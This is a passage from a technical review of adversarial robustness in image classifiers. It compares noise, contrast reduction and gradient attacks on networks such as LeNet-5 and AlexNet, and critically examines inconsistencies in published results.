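where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Suppose that noise with σ = 0.1 changes the label of a CIFAR-10 image in 1% of draws. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, a flat boundary must be 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, which is 24 times as far. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would have a length of about 0.17 and would usually fall short of the boundary in any direction.

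Reducing a network's error rate on noisy inputs moves the boundary only a little farther away. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance from the input to a flat boundary would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10^−15 for the boundary to be more than 5 away. Testing with a hundred draws of noise can't distinguish such a network from one with an error rate of one in a million, since neither would be likely to make any mistakes.

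They tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the σ at which noise caused 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary, including those for networks trained on noisy images. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose boundary was farther away than the formula predicted from its errors in noise. PGD, like any attack, gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

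Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how few normally distributed points can lie near a region of known probability. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors with probability μ < 1/2, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23 for any network. But the bound applies to the noisy images, not the clean one, which could be much farther from an error if the boundary curved around it. Predicting the clean image's distance still requires assuming a flat boundary.

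### Where the flat boundary is a poor model

The prediction can be far off for a single image. Ford and colleagues describe a panda photograph that an ImageNet network labelled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noise draws at σ = 0.08, which predicts a boundary 0.246 away. PGD aimed at a chosen wrong label found an error at 0.189, but PGD with a free choice of label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. Noise errors in one class may be a poor guide to the boundary with another. For a CIFAR-10 image, they report a predicted distance of 0.081, but PGD found an error at 0.159. The error rate they print for that image, 0.21%, would predict 0.115, which is still too short.

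Real gradients aren't random directions either. In one experiment, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of ImageNet photographs. On photographs with a lot of white, VGG-19 sometimes tolerated more noise than their formula allowed. They suggest this is because white areas are often background, so the network's sensitivity to those pixels isn't random.

The clearest exception is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When Ford and colleagues gave it images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of them correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which erases any change too small to cross it. If the threshold is 0.5, a change of 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has about the same L2 length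 as a change of 0.3 to every pixel (8.4 before clipping), but it moves about 5% of the pixels across the threshold, or about 37 pixels in a 28 × 28 image.

Flat boundaries also can't fully explain universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that the directions perpendicular to the boundary near different images span more dimensions than there are classes. If the boundaries were flat, a universal change would then have to be much larger than those that work, and the paper attributes the difference to curvature. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) develops a similar model, in which moving along strongly curved directions changes the class and moving along flat ones has almost no effect.

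Curvature in the decision boundary can greatly affect a targeted attack while barely affecting noise. Suppose a CIFAR-10 boundary is flat except in one direction, where it bends towards the image with a radius of 1. Moving a distance s in that direction brings the boundary closer by about s²/2, so a deliberate move of 0.5 brings it about 0.125 closer. Noise with a length of 5.54 spreads over 3,072 dimensions and moves only about 0.1 in the curved direction, which brings the boundary 0.005 closer. This fits the boundary slices in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020). Some were flat and others highly curved, but in slices through two random directions the boundary was usually far from the image.

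Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured these shapes directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They say their method corrects errors in earlier estimates of curvature. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50. A single flat boundary would allow only one such direction, and a ten-class network with flat boundaries would allow at most nine. But the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and on an ordinary network the image changes needed to reach it were still hard to see in the fiftieth direction.

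They also measured the distance in random mixtures of these directions, and the boundary was usually only a little farther away. However, they left out mixtures that would have pushed a pixel out of its valid range before reaching the boundary, and these made up as many as 60% of the mixtures on the ordinary network. Noise over the whole image moves only a little along these directions, because on average only about √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length lies in any given set of 50.

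The decision boundary curved more in these adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training moved it farther from the images and flattened it, with less flattening in random directions. On ordinary networks, the boundary near an image tended to bend away from it, so noise might need to be even larger than a flat-boundary model predicts. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images did.

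*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the number of dimensions filled by the region that a network assigns to a class. Among ImageNet networks from the RobustBench ranking, those with higher L∞ robust accuracy had class regions that filled fewer dimensions and were farther from images of pure random noise. The paper argues that a smaller region is harder to reach from an arbitrary point, so an attack needs a larger change. But this evidence is a correlation across networks that also differ in other ways, and the distances were measured from pure noise rather than from photographs with noise added.

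## All six attacks on the same networks

For a digit classifier with a flat boundary, an attacker who tries a hundred draws of noise needs each one to be about eleven times as long as FGM's change for an even chance of success. Siddique and Hoque ran all six attacks on the same networks, so their results allow a rough check of that prediction. *Defensive Approximation* had proposed low-power, slightly inaccurate hardware as a protection against adversarial examples, and Siddique and Hoque mainly wanted to know whether it protects networks in general. They designed the experiment around that question, so the comparison between attacks is less direct than it looks.

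### The networks and the procedure

Multipliers use more energy than the other arithmetic circuits in a neural-network chip. An approximate multiplier uses less energy but gets some products slightly wrong. Siddique and Hoque took theirs from EvoApprox8b, a library of such circuits, and put them in the convolutional layers of two networks:

- LeNet-5, a small network with two rounds of convolution and pooling, a further convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. It labels 98% of MNIST digits correctly.
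- AlexNet, which has five convolutional, three pooling and two fully connected layers. It labels 81% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

They discarded any multiplier that brought clean accuracy below 90% on LeNet-5 or 75% on AlexNet. This left eight approximate versions of LeNet-5 and seven of AlexNet, labelled M2, M3 and so on. M1 is the version with the exact multiplier. All versions, including M1, are quantised, meaning they compute with 8-bit fixed-point numbers instead of the usual floating-point ones.

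Four of the six attacks come in both L2 and L∞ versions, making ten attacks, each run at ten budgets from 0 to 2. For each test image, Foolbox attacked the original network, which has exact multipliers and no quantisation. The quantised networks then labelled the resulting image, and Siddique and Hoque counted the errors. This setup assumes the attacker knows the network's layout but not that the hardware is inexact.

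Every result involves transfer, even for M1, because the attack never used the network being tested. Under L∞ PGD at a budget of 0.2, quantisation raised LeNet-5's accuracy by 58 percentage points, to 59% for M1, so the original must have scored about 1%. This is a surprising gain from a change of number format. If 8 bits cover the brightness range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 spans 51 levels, so rounding the pixels can't erase it.

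### Results on digits

M1, the exact LeNet-5, had a clean accuracy of 98%. Under the L∞ attacks its accuracy was:

| L∞ budget | FGM | BIM | PGD | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.10 | 94% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.15 | 89% | 77% | 80% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 77% | 54% | 59% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 1.00 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
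| 1.50 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In L2, accuracy stayed at 98% under all six attacks up to a budget of 0.25. At larger budgets it was:

| L2 budget | FGM | BIM | PGD | Contrast reduction | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 96% | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1.50 | 94% | 86% | 91% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2.00 | 89% | 69% | 81% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

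Siddique and Hoque don't give the pixel scale, but the L∞ results for FGM fit a brightness range of 0 to 1. On that scale, a step of 1 or more turns every pixel with a nonzero gradient fully black or fully white, so budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2 should all produce the same image. The accuracies at those three budgets are identical on all nine versions of LeNet-5. The digit has disappeared at these budgets, and 10% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve.

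### Why BIM beat PGD and FGM

BIM lowered M1's accuracy more than PGD did at every budget where their scores differ. Foolbox's default settings could explain this, although Siddique and Hoque don't report the number of steps, the step size or the Foolbox version. On a linear classifier, the default L2 version of PGD has about 84% of BIM's effect, so PGD at a budget of 2 should do about as much damage as BIM at 1.7. Interpolating between BIM's scores at 1.5 and 2 gives an accuracy of about 80% at 1.7, compared with PGD's actual 81% at 2.

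Clipping could explain FGM's weakness in L2. On digits, it removes about half of FGM's effect on the score but only about 30% of BIM's, because BIM's later steps can make up for lost length. By this estimate, FGM at an L2 size of 2 should match BIM at 1.4. Interpolating BIM's results gives 87% at that size, close to FGM's actual 89%.

In L∞, BIM can't make up for the perturbation lost to clipping, because each pixel has its own limit and the unused part can't be transferred to other pixels. On a linear classifier, FGM and BIM would therefore reach the same image, so the 23-point gap between them at 0.2 suggests that the loss is noticeably curved over that distance. An L∞ step of 0.2 can have an L2 length of up to 5.6, far more than the L2 attacks were allowed.

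### Noise and gradients in the same unit

The L2 budgets are too small to show an effect from noise. On digits, L2 noise of length 2 is about as strong as L∞ uniform noise of 0.12, and L∞ noise had no visible effect even at 0.25, the last budget before 0.5. Contrast reduction is also mild at an L2 budget of 2, removing only about 14% of the contrast.

The L∞ results for noise cover a wider range and allow a better comparison. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, uniform noise has an L2 length of about 8 and lowers M1's accuracy to 95%. PGD reaches the same accuracy with an L2 budget of 1, and BIM with about 0.8, by interpolation. The noise is therefore 8 to 10 times as long as the gradient attacks' changes before clipping, and about 6 to 7 times as long after it. The flat-boundary estimate was 11, but accuracy dropped by only three points and scores are rounded to whole percentages, so the data are too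 coarse to expect closer agreement.

The estimate fails at an L∞ size of 1, where it predicts an accuracy of at least 87% but M1 scored 48%. Noise of that size can turn a black pixel white. It moves the image so far that the nearest part of the boundary no longer reliably indicates which errors the noise can cause.

### Photographs are easier to spoil with noise

For AlexNet, Siddique and Hoque published full results only for contrast reduction and noise. They left out the corresponding gradient results because the exact and approximate networks performed so similarly. On M1, the exact version, clean accuracy was 80% in these tests, slightly below the 81% they give for the original, and accuracy under attack was:

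| Budget | L∞ uniform noise | L2 uniform noise | L2 Gaussian noise | L2 contrast reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 57% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 47% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| 2.00 | 0% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

L∞ noise of 0.25 had no visible effect on LeNet-5's accuracy on digits but cut AlexNet's accuracy on photographs by more than half. The reason seems to be that the photographs are closer to the decision boundary. Their larger number of pixels doesn't explain the difference, because against a flat boundary only the typical change per pixel matters. Before clipping, a hundred draws at 0.25 have a 50% chance of at least one success on an image about 0.36 from the boundary in L2. More than half of the photographs that AlexNet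 labels correctly seem to be at least that close. Very few digits are, since even BIM lowered LeNet-5's accuracy by only one point at an L2 budget of 0.5.

The two versions of uniform noise have similar effects when their sizes are measured in the same unit. On a CIFAR-10 image, L∞ noise of 0.05 has an L2 length of about 1.6. It left AlexNet at 74%, while L2 noise left it at 75% with a budget of 1.5 and 73% with a budget of 2.

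A separate transfer test does include one gradient result for AlexNet. L∞ BIM with a budget of 0.05 reduced the accuracy of an approximate AlexNet from 53% to 10% on CIFAR-10, whereas noise with the same budget reduced M1's accuracy only from 80% to 74%. The difference between the two networks is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the starting figure of 53% is puzzling, since the approximate AlexNets in the main tests had clean accuracies of 78% to 80%.

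### What approximation changed

The effect of approximation depended on the multiplier. M2 and M3 matched M1's clean accuracy on digits and usually stayed within about five points of it under the gradient attacks. M8 and M9 did much worse:

| Attack on LeNet-5 | M1 (exact) | M8 | M9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| FGM, L∞ 0.2 | 77% | 52% | 41% |
| BIM, L∞ 0.2 | 54% | 23% | 25% |
| PGD, L∞ 0.2 | 59% | 24% | 32% |
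| Uniform noise, L∞ 0.5 | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| Uniform noise, L∞ 1 | 48% | 18% | 18% |
| PGD, L2 2 | 81% | 55% | 57% |
| Contrast reduction, L2 1.5 | 98% | 87% | 45% |
| Contrast reduction, L2 2 | 98% | 84% | 51% |
| Gaussian noise, L2 2 | 98% | 90% | 93% |

Siddique and Hoque argue that multipliers with larger average errors make a network less accurate and less robust. M8's multiplier has an average error of 1.54%, compared with 1.12% for M7's. M8's clean accuracy is six points lower than M7's, and BIM at L∞ 0.2 lowers M8's accuracy by 67 points, compared with 56 for M7.

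Under L∞ FGM, M9's accuracy falls to 71% at a budget of 0.05, rises to 83% at 0.15 and falls to 41% at 0.2. Average error doesn't explain this behaviour. Siddique and Hoque attribute such irregularities to approximation errors that depend on the data. An approximate multiplier may be accurate for some numbers and inaccurate for others.

Contrast reduction could trigger such errors on a large scale, which might explain why M9 is so sensitive to it. Most of a digit image is black background, and contrast reduction moves those pixels all to the same new value. At an L2 budget of 1.5, that value is about 14 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the multiplier is inaccurate for 14, the same error occurs across the whole background, and the errors can add up instead of cancelling. L∞ FGM has a similar effect, since it sets many background pixels to exactly ε. Foolbox could not target these errors deliberately,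 because it had no access to the approximate network.

A preliminary test by Siddique and Hoque also shows that approximation can help against one attack and hurt against another. They compared exact and approximate versions of LeNet-5 and a simple feed-forward network, using a multiplier that isn't among M1 to M9. Under L∞ PGD, both approximate networks did better than the exact ones. Under contrast reduction, the approximate feed-forward network lost accuracy as the budget grew, and the approximate LeNet-5 lost more than 75 points at a budget of around 0.5, where the attack removes only about 4% of the contrast.

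The headline result, given in the abstract, is that an attack can lower an approximate network's accuracy by 53% while lowering the exact network's by as little as 0.06%. The attack is contrast reduction at an L2 budget of 1.5, and in the text Siddique and Hoque attribute the 53% loss to M8. But M8 fell only from 90% to 87%. M9 fell to 45%, which is 53 points below the *exact* network's clean accuracy of 98%. Elsewhere, Siddique and Hoque generally measure an approximate network's loss from its own clean accuracy, and on that basis M9 lost 48 points.

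The same mix-up may have occurred with L∞ uniform noise. The text gives M8 a loss of 75% at a budget of 1, but M8 fell from 90% to 18%, a loss of 72 points, while M9 fell from 93% to 18%, a loss of 75. Neither correction affects the main conclusion, since a loss of 48 points still shows that approximate hardware doesn't protect a network in general.

### A sudden fall to zero

Under BIM and PGD, M1 classifies more than half of its images correctly at an L∞ budget of 0.2 and none at 0.25. Every approximate LeNet-5 also falls to zero at 0.25, whether it scored 23% or 59% at 0.2. Under FGM, M1's accuracy drops by only 16 points between the same two budgets.

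A real drop of this kind would require an odd distribution of images. M1 would start misclassifying about 44% of its test images at budgets between 0 and 0.2, then nearly all of the 54% it still classified correctly between 0.2 and 0.25. Foolbox's default versions of BIM and PGD scale their steps with the budget, so there is no obvious reason for them to become much stronger at that point. Different settings for the larger budgets could produce the drop.

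A mix-up between networks is also possible. The original LeNet-5, without quantisation, was about 1% accurate under PGD at a budget of 0.2, so it would probably score close to 0% at 0.25. If the zeros came from that network and the earlier figures from the quantised ones, the sudden fall would be an artefact. The published results don't show whether this happened. The order of the attacks at budgets up to 0.2 is the same either way, but the fall shouldn't count as evidence that iterative attacks have a sharp threshold.

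### Noise results that match clean accuracy

The L2 noise tests on LeNet-5 covered two kinds of noise, nine networks and nine budgets above zero, for a total of 162 results. In 159 of them, accuracy equals the network's clean accuracy to the nearest percentage point. In the other three, it is one point higher.

Weak noise is enough to explain M1's result. A hundred draws of noise of length 2 are likely to fool a network only if its boundary is within about 0.18 of the image, and BIM had no visible effect on M1 even at 0.25. This argument doesn't apply to M8 and M9. They make different errors from the original network, and M9 lost nearly half its accuracy to a contrast change shorter than the strongest noise. If those networks really received images with noise of length 2, one would expect at least a few results to move by a point or two.

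The results look more like Foolbox returned clean images after failed attacks. Noise of this size would rarely fool the original network, so nearly every image would come back unaltered and every quantised network would score its usual accuracy. Contrast reduction at a fixed size returns an altered image whether or not it succeeds, which would explain why that attack affects M9 and noise does not. L∞ noise also changes almost nothing on any of the nine networks up to a budget of 0.25, but at 0.5, where it presumably starts to fool the original network, all nine lose accuracy.

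If this explanation is right, the L2 noise results on digits show how rarely noise fools the original LeNet-5, but they don't test how well the approximate networks classify noisy images.

### Other figures to treat with care

Some of the AlexNet results look like copies. Five of the eight AlexNets have exactly the same accuracy under contrast reduction and Gaussian noise at all ten budgets, although the two attacks change an image in unrelated ways. On M3, accuracy under contrast reduction falls to 74% at a budget of 0.25, then returns to 80% at every larger budget. The last three values before it returns to 80% (78%, 76% and 74%) match M3's accuracy under Gaussian noise at budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2. Misplaced entries seem more likely than M3 becoming more accurate as contrast falls. The similar AlexNet results are therefore weak evidence that the two attacks are equally strong.

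The transfer test contains an even stranger result. Siddique and Hoque made adversarial digits with L∞ BIM at a budget of 0.05 on both exact networks and tried them on approximate ones:

| Images made on | Approximate LeNet-5, before and after | Approximate AlexNet, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98% and 97% | 67% and 43% |
| AlexNet | 98% and 9% | 67% and 11% |

They conclude that the attacks transfer better when the attacker doesn't know the type of network. Taken at face value, the first column also means that LeNet-5's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 would be at most 9%, not the 97% found in the main tests.

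A change of 0.05 is very small to have such an effect on digits. FGSM needed a budget of 0.3 to bring the ordinary digit network of Mądry and colleagues down to 6.4% accuracy, even with access to the network's own gradients. A mistake in resizing or rescaling images for the other network could have lowered accuracy by itself. Preparing clean images the same way would test this by showing whether LeNet-5 still labels 98% of them correctly.

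### How transfer and the choice of attacks limit the comparison

The experiment supports the expected order of the attacks on undefended networks. On digits, all three gradient attacks do more damage than noise at every L∞ budget from 0.05 to 1, and more than noise or contrast reduction at L2 budgets of 1 and above. But the experiment can't show how much of this advantage comes from the gradient and how much from feedback, because contrast reduction and noise use neither. Siddique and Hoque didn't include an adaptive label-only attack or a score-based one, which would have used feedback without the gradient.

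Transfer also affects the attacks differently. Repeated noise stops at the first draw that fools the original network, and that draw may have put the image only just across the decision boundary. A slightly different network can easily classify such an image correctly. BIM and PGD normally keep raising the loss until their steps run out, so their images may end up further inside the wrong class. The AlexNet results fit this account. With L∞ noise of 0.25, M1 scored 37% and the approximate networks scored between 37% and 50%. The approximate networks could be more resistant to noise, or the noise could have been just strong enough to fool the original network but not the others.

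Each condition was also tested on only one trained copy of each network, so there is no estimate of how much the results would vary between copies. LeNet-5 dates from 1998 and AlexNet from 2012, and neither had adversarial training here. The gaps could be much larger or smaller on a bigger or more robust network.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison with all six attacks. The closest later work concerns the hardware. *Leveraging Quantization and Approximate Computing to Enhance Adversarial Defense* (Elias, 2025) tested quantised and approximate residual networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, BIM and PGD, and found that approximation didn't undo the benefit of quantisation, contrary to what Siddique and Hoque reported. *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning* (Della Torca, 2025) and *Robust DCNN* (2026) also report gains in robustness from approximate hardware.

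## Noise, contrast and gradient attacks on other networks

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested another ordinary digit network and found the same order as Siddique and Hoque. BIM needed the smallest changes, FGM slightly larger ones and noise far larger ones. This order did not hold on a network trained on PGD images.

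### Smallest changes on three kinds of digit classifier

Schott and colleagues used an early version of Foolbox to search for the smallest change that fooled each classifier on each image. They report the median, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. An image that the classifier got wrong from the start counts as a change of zero, and a failed attack counts as infinite. Three of their six classifiers matter most here:

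- An ordinary convolutional network.
- The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images with an L∞ budget of 0.3.
- ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which Schott and colleagues designed. It has a separate generative model for each digit, which has learned to produce images of that digit. To classify an image, ABS searches each model for the closest match it can produce and picks the digit whose model explains the image best.

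The search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly, so the gradient attacks used numerical estimates instead. The table gives the median L2 change, followed by the accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2; 96% | 5.4; 96% | 10.9; 98% |
| FGM | 1.4; 48% | Infinite; 96% | 3.5; 89% |
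| BIM | 1.1; 13% | 4.8; 88% | 3.1; 87% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2; 21% | 1.4; 37% | 2.6; 83% |
| Best of all L2 attacks | 1.1; 8% | 1.4; 35% | 2.3; 80% |

On the ordinary network, noise had to be 4.7 times as long as BIM's change. If the boundary were flat, the factor would be 11 for a hundred draws. Extra draws don't explain the difference, since even a thousand would only lower the predicted factor to about 9. Clipping may explain some of it. On a black-and-white digit, clipped noise with a length of 5.2 includes a uniform fade that removes about 21% of the contrast, and the network may react more to the fade than to the random part. The boundary may also curve at that distance from the image.

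On the PGD-trained network, noise did better than FGM, which failed on more than half of the images, and BIM did only slightly better than noise. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, found changes with a median size of 1.4 in L2, so the network isn't especially robust by that measure. The gradient attacks missed these changes. Schott and colleagues point out that without the Boundary Attack, the network would have looked far more robust than it is.

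The usual order returned on ABS, where noise again needed a change nearly five times as large as the smallest that any attack found. The one other exception was a version of ABS that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image. There the median change was 5.6 for noise and 6.0 for the Boundary Attack. But for this classifier, Schott and colleagues shrank every successful change to an image afterwards, by moving each altered pixel back to its clean value or to the threshold. Most noise never crosses the threshold, so this step removes much of it, and 5.6 is not the median for plain noise.

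They also ran gradient attacks in L∞. BIM needed a median change of 0.08 on the ordinary network and 0.36 on the PGD-trained one. They didn't test L∞ noise or any contrast reduction, so we can't rank those two from their results.

### One budget for every norm

Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, ran a much wider set of attacks, including all six compared here. They used 17 Foolbox attacks, most of them in several norms, for a total of 40 combinations. For each combination, they used one network to alter 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 from each class, and then tested the altered photographs on LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11.

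Idika and Akturk set the budget to 1.0 in every norm because this let every attack produce a significant number of adversarial examples. But a budget of 1.0 allows very different changes depending on the norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which are assumed in the table to run from 0 to 1 and typically lie 0.25 from mid-grey. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Norm | Change per pixel value, if spread evenly | Contrast that a fade to mid-grey can remove |
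|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.0003 | 0.1% |
| L2 | 0.018 | 7% |
| L∞ | 1 | 100% |

An L∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker replace a photograph with any other picture, while an L1 budget of 1, spread evenly over the whole image, changes each pixel by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255.

Eleven of the 40 combinations caused clearly more errors than the rest, and ten of them are L∞ attacks, including uniform noise, inversion of the image and contrast reduction by linear search. The eleventh rotates and shifts the image and has no norm. The only L∞ attack outside this group is contrast reduction by binary search. The linear search follows the same path towards grey whichever norm the user picks, so the budget is the most likely reason it was among the strongest attacks in L∞ but not in L1 or L2.

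L∞ BIM, FGSM and PGD caused the most errors on every network. This agrees with the usual order but is weak evidence for it, because the gradient attacks had the advantage of a larger change as well as a better direction. At a budget of 1, FGSM leaves almost nothing of the photograph, while L∞ uniform noise changes pixel values by only half as much on average before clipping and leaves some of it.

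Idika and Akturk noticed the visible damage and measured it with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and is close to 1 when they look alike. Many images altered by L∞ attacks scored low. The two researchers suggest counting an attack as stronger if it causes many errors while keeping the similarity high, which would penalise the attacks at the top of their own ranking.

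The totals also depend on how many images each network mislabels without an attack. LeNet labels only 67% of unaltered test images correctly, so it would get about 165 of 500 wrong. Idika and Akturk picked the images to balance the classes and don't mention removing those that a network already mislabelled. All three networks mislabelled the same 23 images under every attack. Idika and Akturk call these images highly sensitive, but some may be images that all three networks get wrong anyway.

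In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested a ResNet50 trained on L2 PGD images, which labelled 91% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 reduced its accuracy to 87% in L2 and 13% in L∞. They conclude that L∞ changes are "much harder to resist", but on images of this size, an L∞ step of 0.25 can be 55 times as long as an L2 step of 0.25.

The results for smaller budgets suggest that the perturbation's L2 length explains most of the difference. L2 PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 82% with a budget of 0.25 and to 75% with a budget of 0.5. L∞ PGD with a budget of 0.025, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.39, reduced it to 54%. If the L2 results continued in a straight line, accuracy at 1.39 would be about 50%. This is only a rough check, because the number of steps also varied, from 5 to 1,000.

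An attack doesn't always use its full budget. Garaev and colleagues also ran L2 PGD with a budget of 100 on an InceptionV3 network that takes 224 × 224 images. A change that large could turn a typical photograph plain grey, yet the network's accuracy was still 91%. A single FGM step of 0.25 left it at 83%. PGD must have stopped far short of its limit, perhaps because its steps didn't grow with the budget.

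### A comparison from 2026

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) put random Gaussian noise beside FGSM and PGD on more modern networks. They took a ResNet50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNet-V2 that had already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued the training on a new set of images. They then attacked each network with values of ε from 0.001 to 0.5. They don't state the norm, and they report only the lowest and highest accuracy over the whole range. The lowest figures on two of the four image sets were:

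| Network and images | Clean | Noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 40.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 32.7% | 12.9% | 14.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| ResNet50, MNIST | 99.5% | 7.3% | 36.9% | 31.9% |
| MobileNet, MNIST | 99.5% | 90.1% | 10.2% | 69.6% |
| DenseNet, MNIST | 99.7% | 24.7% | 33.2% | 21.2% |

Noise left a higher minimum than FGSM in seven of the twelve pairs of network and image set, a lower one in three and the same one in two. Taken at face value, the usual order holds in most pairs, with some large exceptions.

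The highest accuracies make even that reading doubtful. They should be close to clean accuracy, because an ε of 0.001 changes a pixel by about a quarter of one brightness level. Yet the highest accuracy of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under noise was 51.2%, about 41 points below its clean accuracy. Noise that faint can't lower accuracy so much, so something else in the attack tests probably did, such as preparing the images differently from how they were prepared for training.

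The two ties are also suspicious. On CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DenseNet's lowest and highest accuracies under noise match those under FGSM to two decimal places. Copied entries, or a program that ran the same attack twice, seem more likely than a coincidence. We can't tell from these results whether noise or FGSM does more damage to a fine-tuned network.

### Noise and low contrast without an attacker

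Noise and low contrast also occur in ordinary photographs, and researchers have measured their effects separately from adversarial attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over the kinds of damage found in practice, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst small change that someone could choose.

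Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, compared three networks with people. Each person saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. The networks chose from the same 16. When uniform noise changed each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell as follows:

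| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

People classified images without noise slightly worse than two of the three networks, but they did far better than all three when noise was added. At high noise levels, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as "bottle", while people still spread their answers over the categories. Noise this strong seems to move all images into the region of a single class.

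The gap between people and networks was much smaller at low contrast. At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94%. At 1% contrast, most fell to the 6.25% expected from guessing, but VGG-16 still scored 17.5%. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), a larger study by the same group, collected 82,880 human answers on twelve kinds of distortion. People again had a small advantage over three networks at low contrast and a larger one with uniform noise.

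Hendrycks and Dietterich turned such tests into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise and changes in contrast, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. A network's "corruption error" for each kind is its total error over the five levels, as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50's corruption error was 80 for Gaussian noise and 71 for contrast. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so it improved on AlexNet less for corrupted images than for clean ones.

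They also measured how much accuracy each network loses when the images are damaged. On a scale where AlexNet's loss is 100, ResNet-50 averaged 105 over all 15 kinds of damage, and ResNeXt-101, a larger network that combines more features, averaged 80. The networks in these studies all date from the 2010s, so the figures don't describe today's large vision and vision-language models.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) recommend testing with corruptions and L2 attacks as well as the usual L∞ attacks. They tried 23 measures on several defences and found that some that looked strong on simple measures were weak on others.

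### What training against PGD does for noise and contrast

If PGD training protects a network from the most damaging change to an image within the perturbation budget, it also protects the network from every other change within that budget, including additive noise and contrast reduction.

The amount of fading an L∞ budget covers depends on the images. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can remove 60% of the contrast from a black-and-white digit. Schott and colleagues found that their L∞ attacks combined left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 88% accuracy at this budget. If that estimate is roughly right, the network would also label at least about 88% of digits correctly after any fade of up to 60%. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or 0.031, which covers a fade of only 6% on a photograph with some pure black or white in it. PGD training at that budget therefore doesn't guarantee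 accuracy on a photograph that has lost half its contrast.

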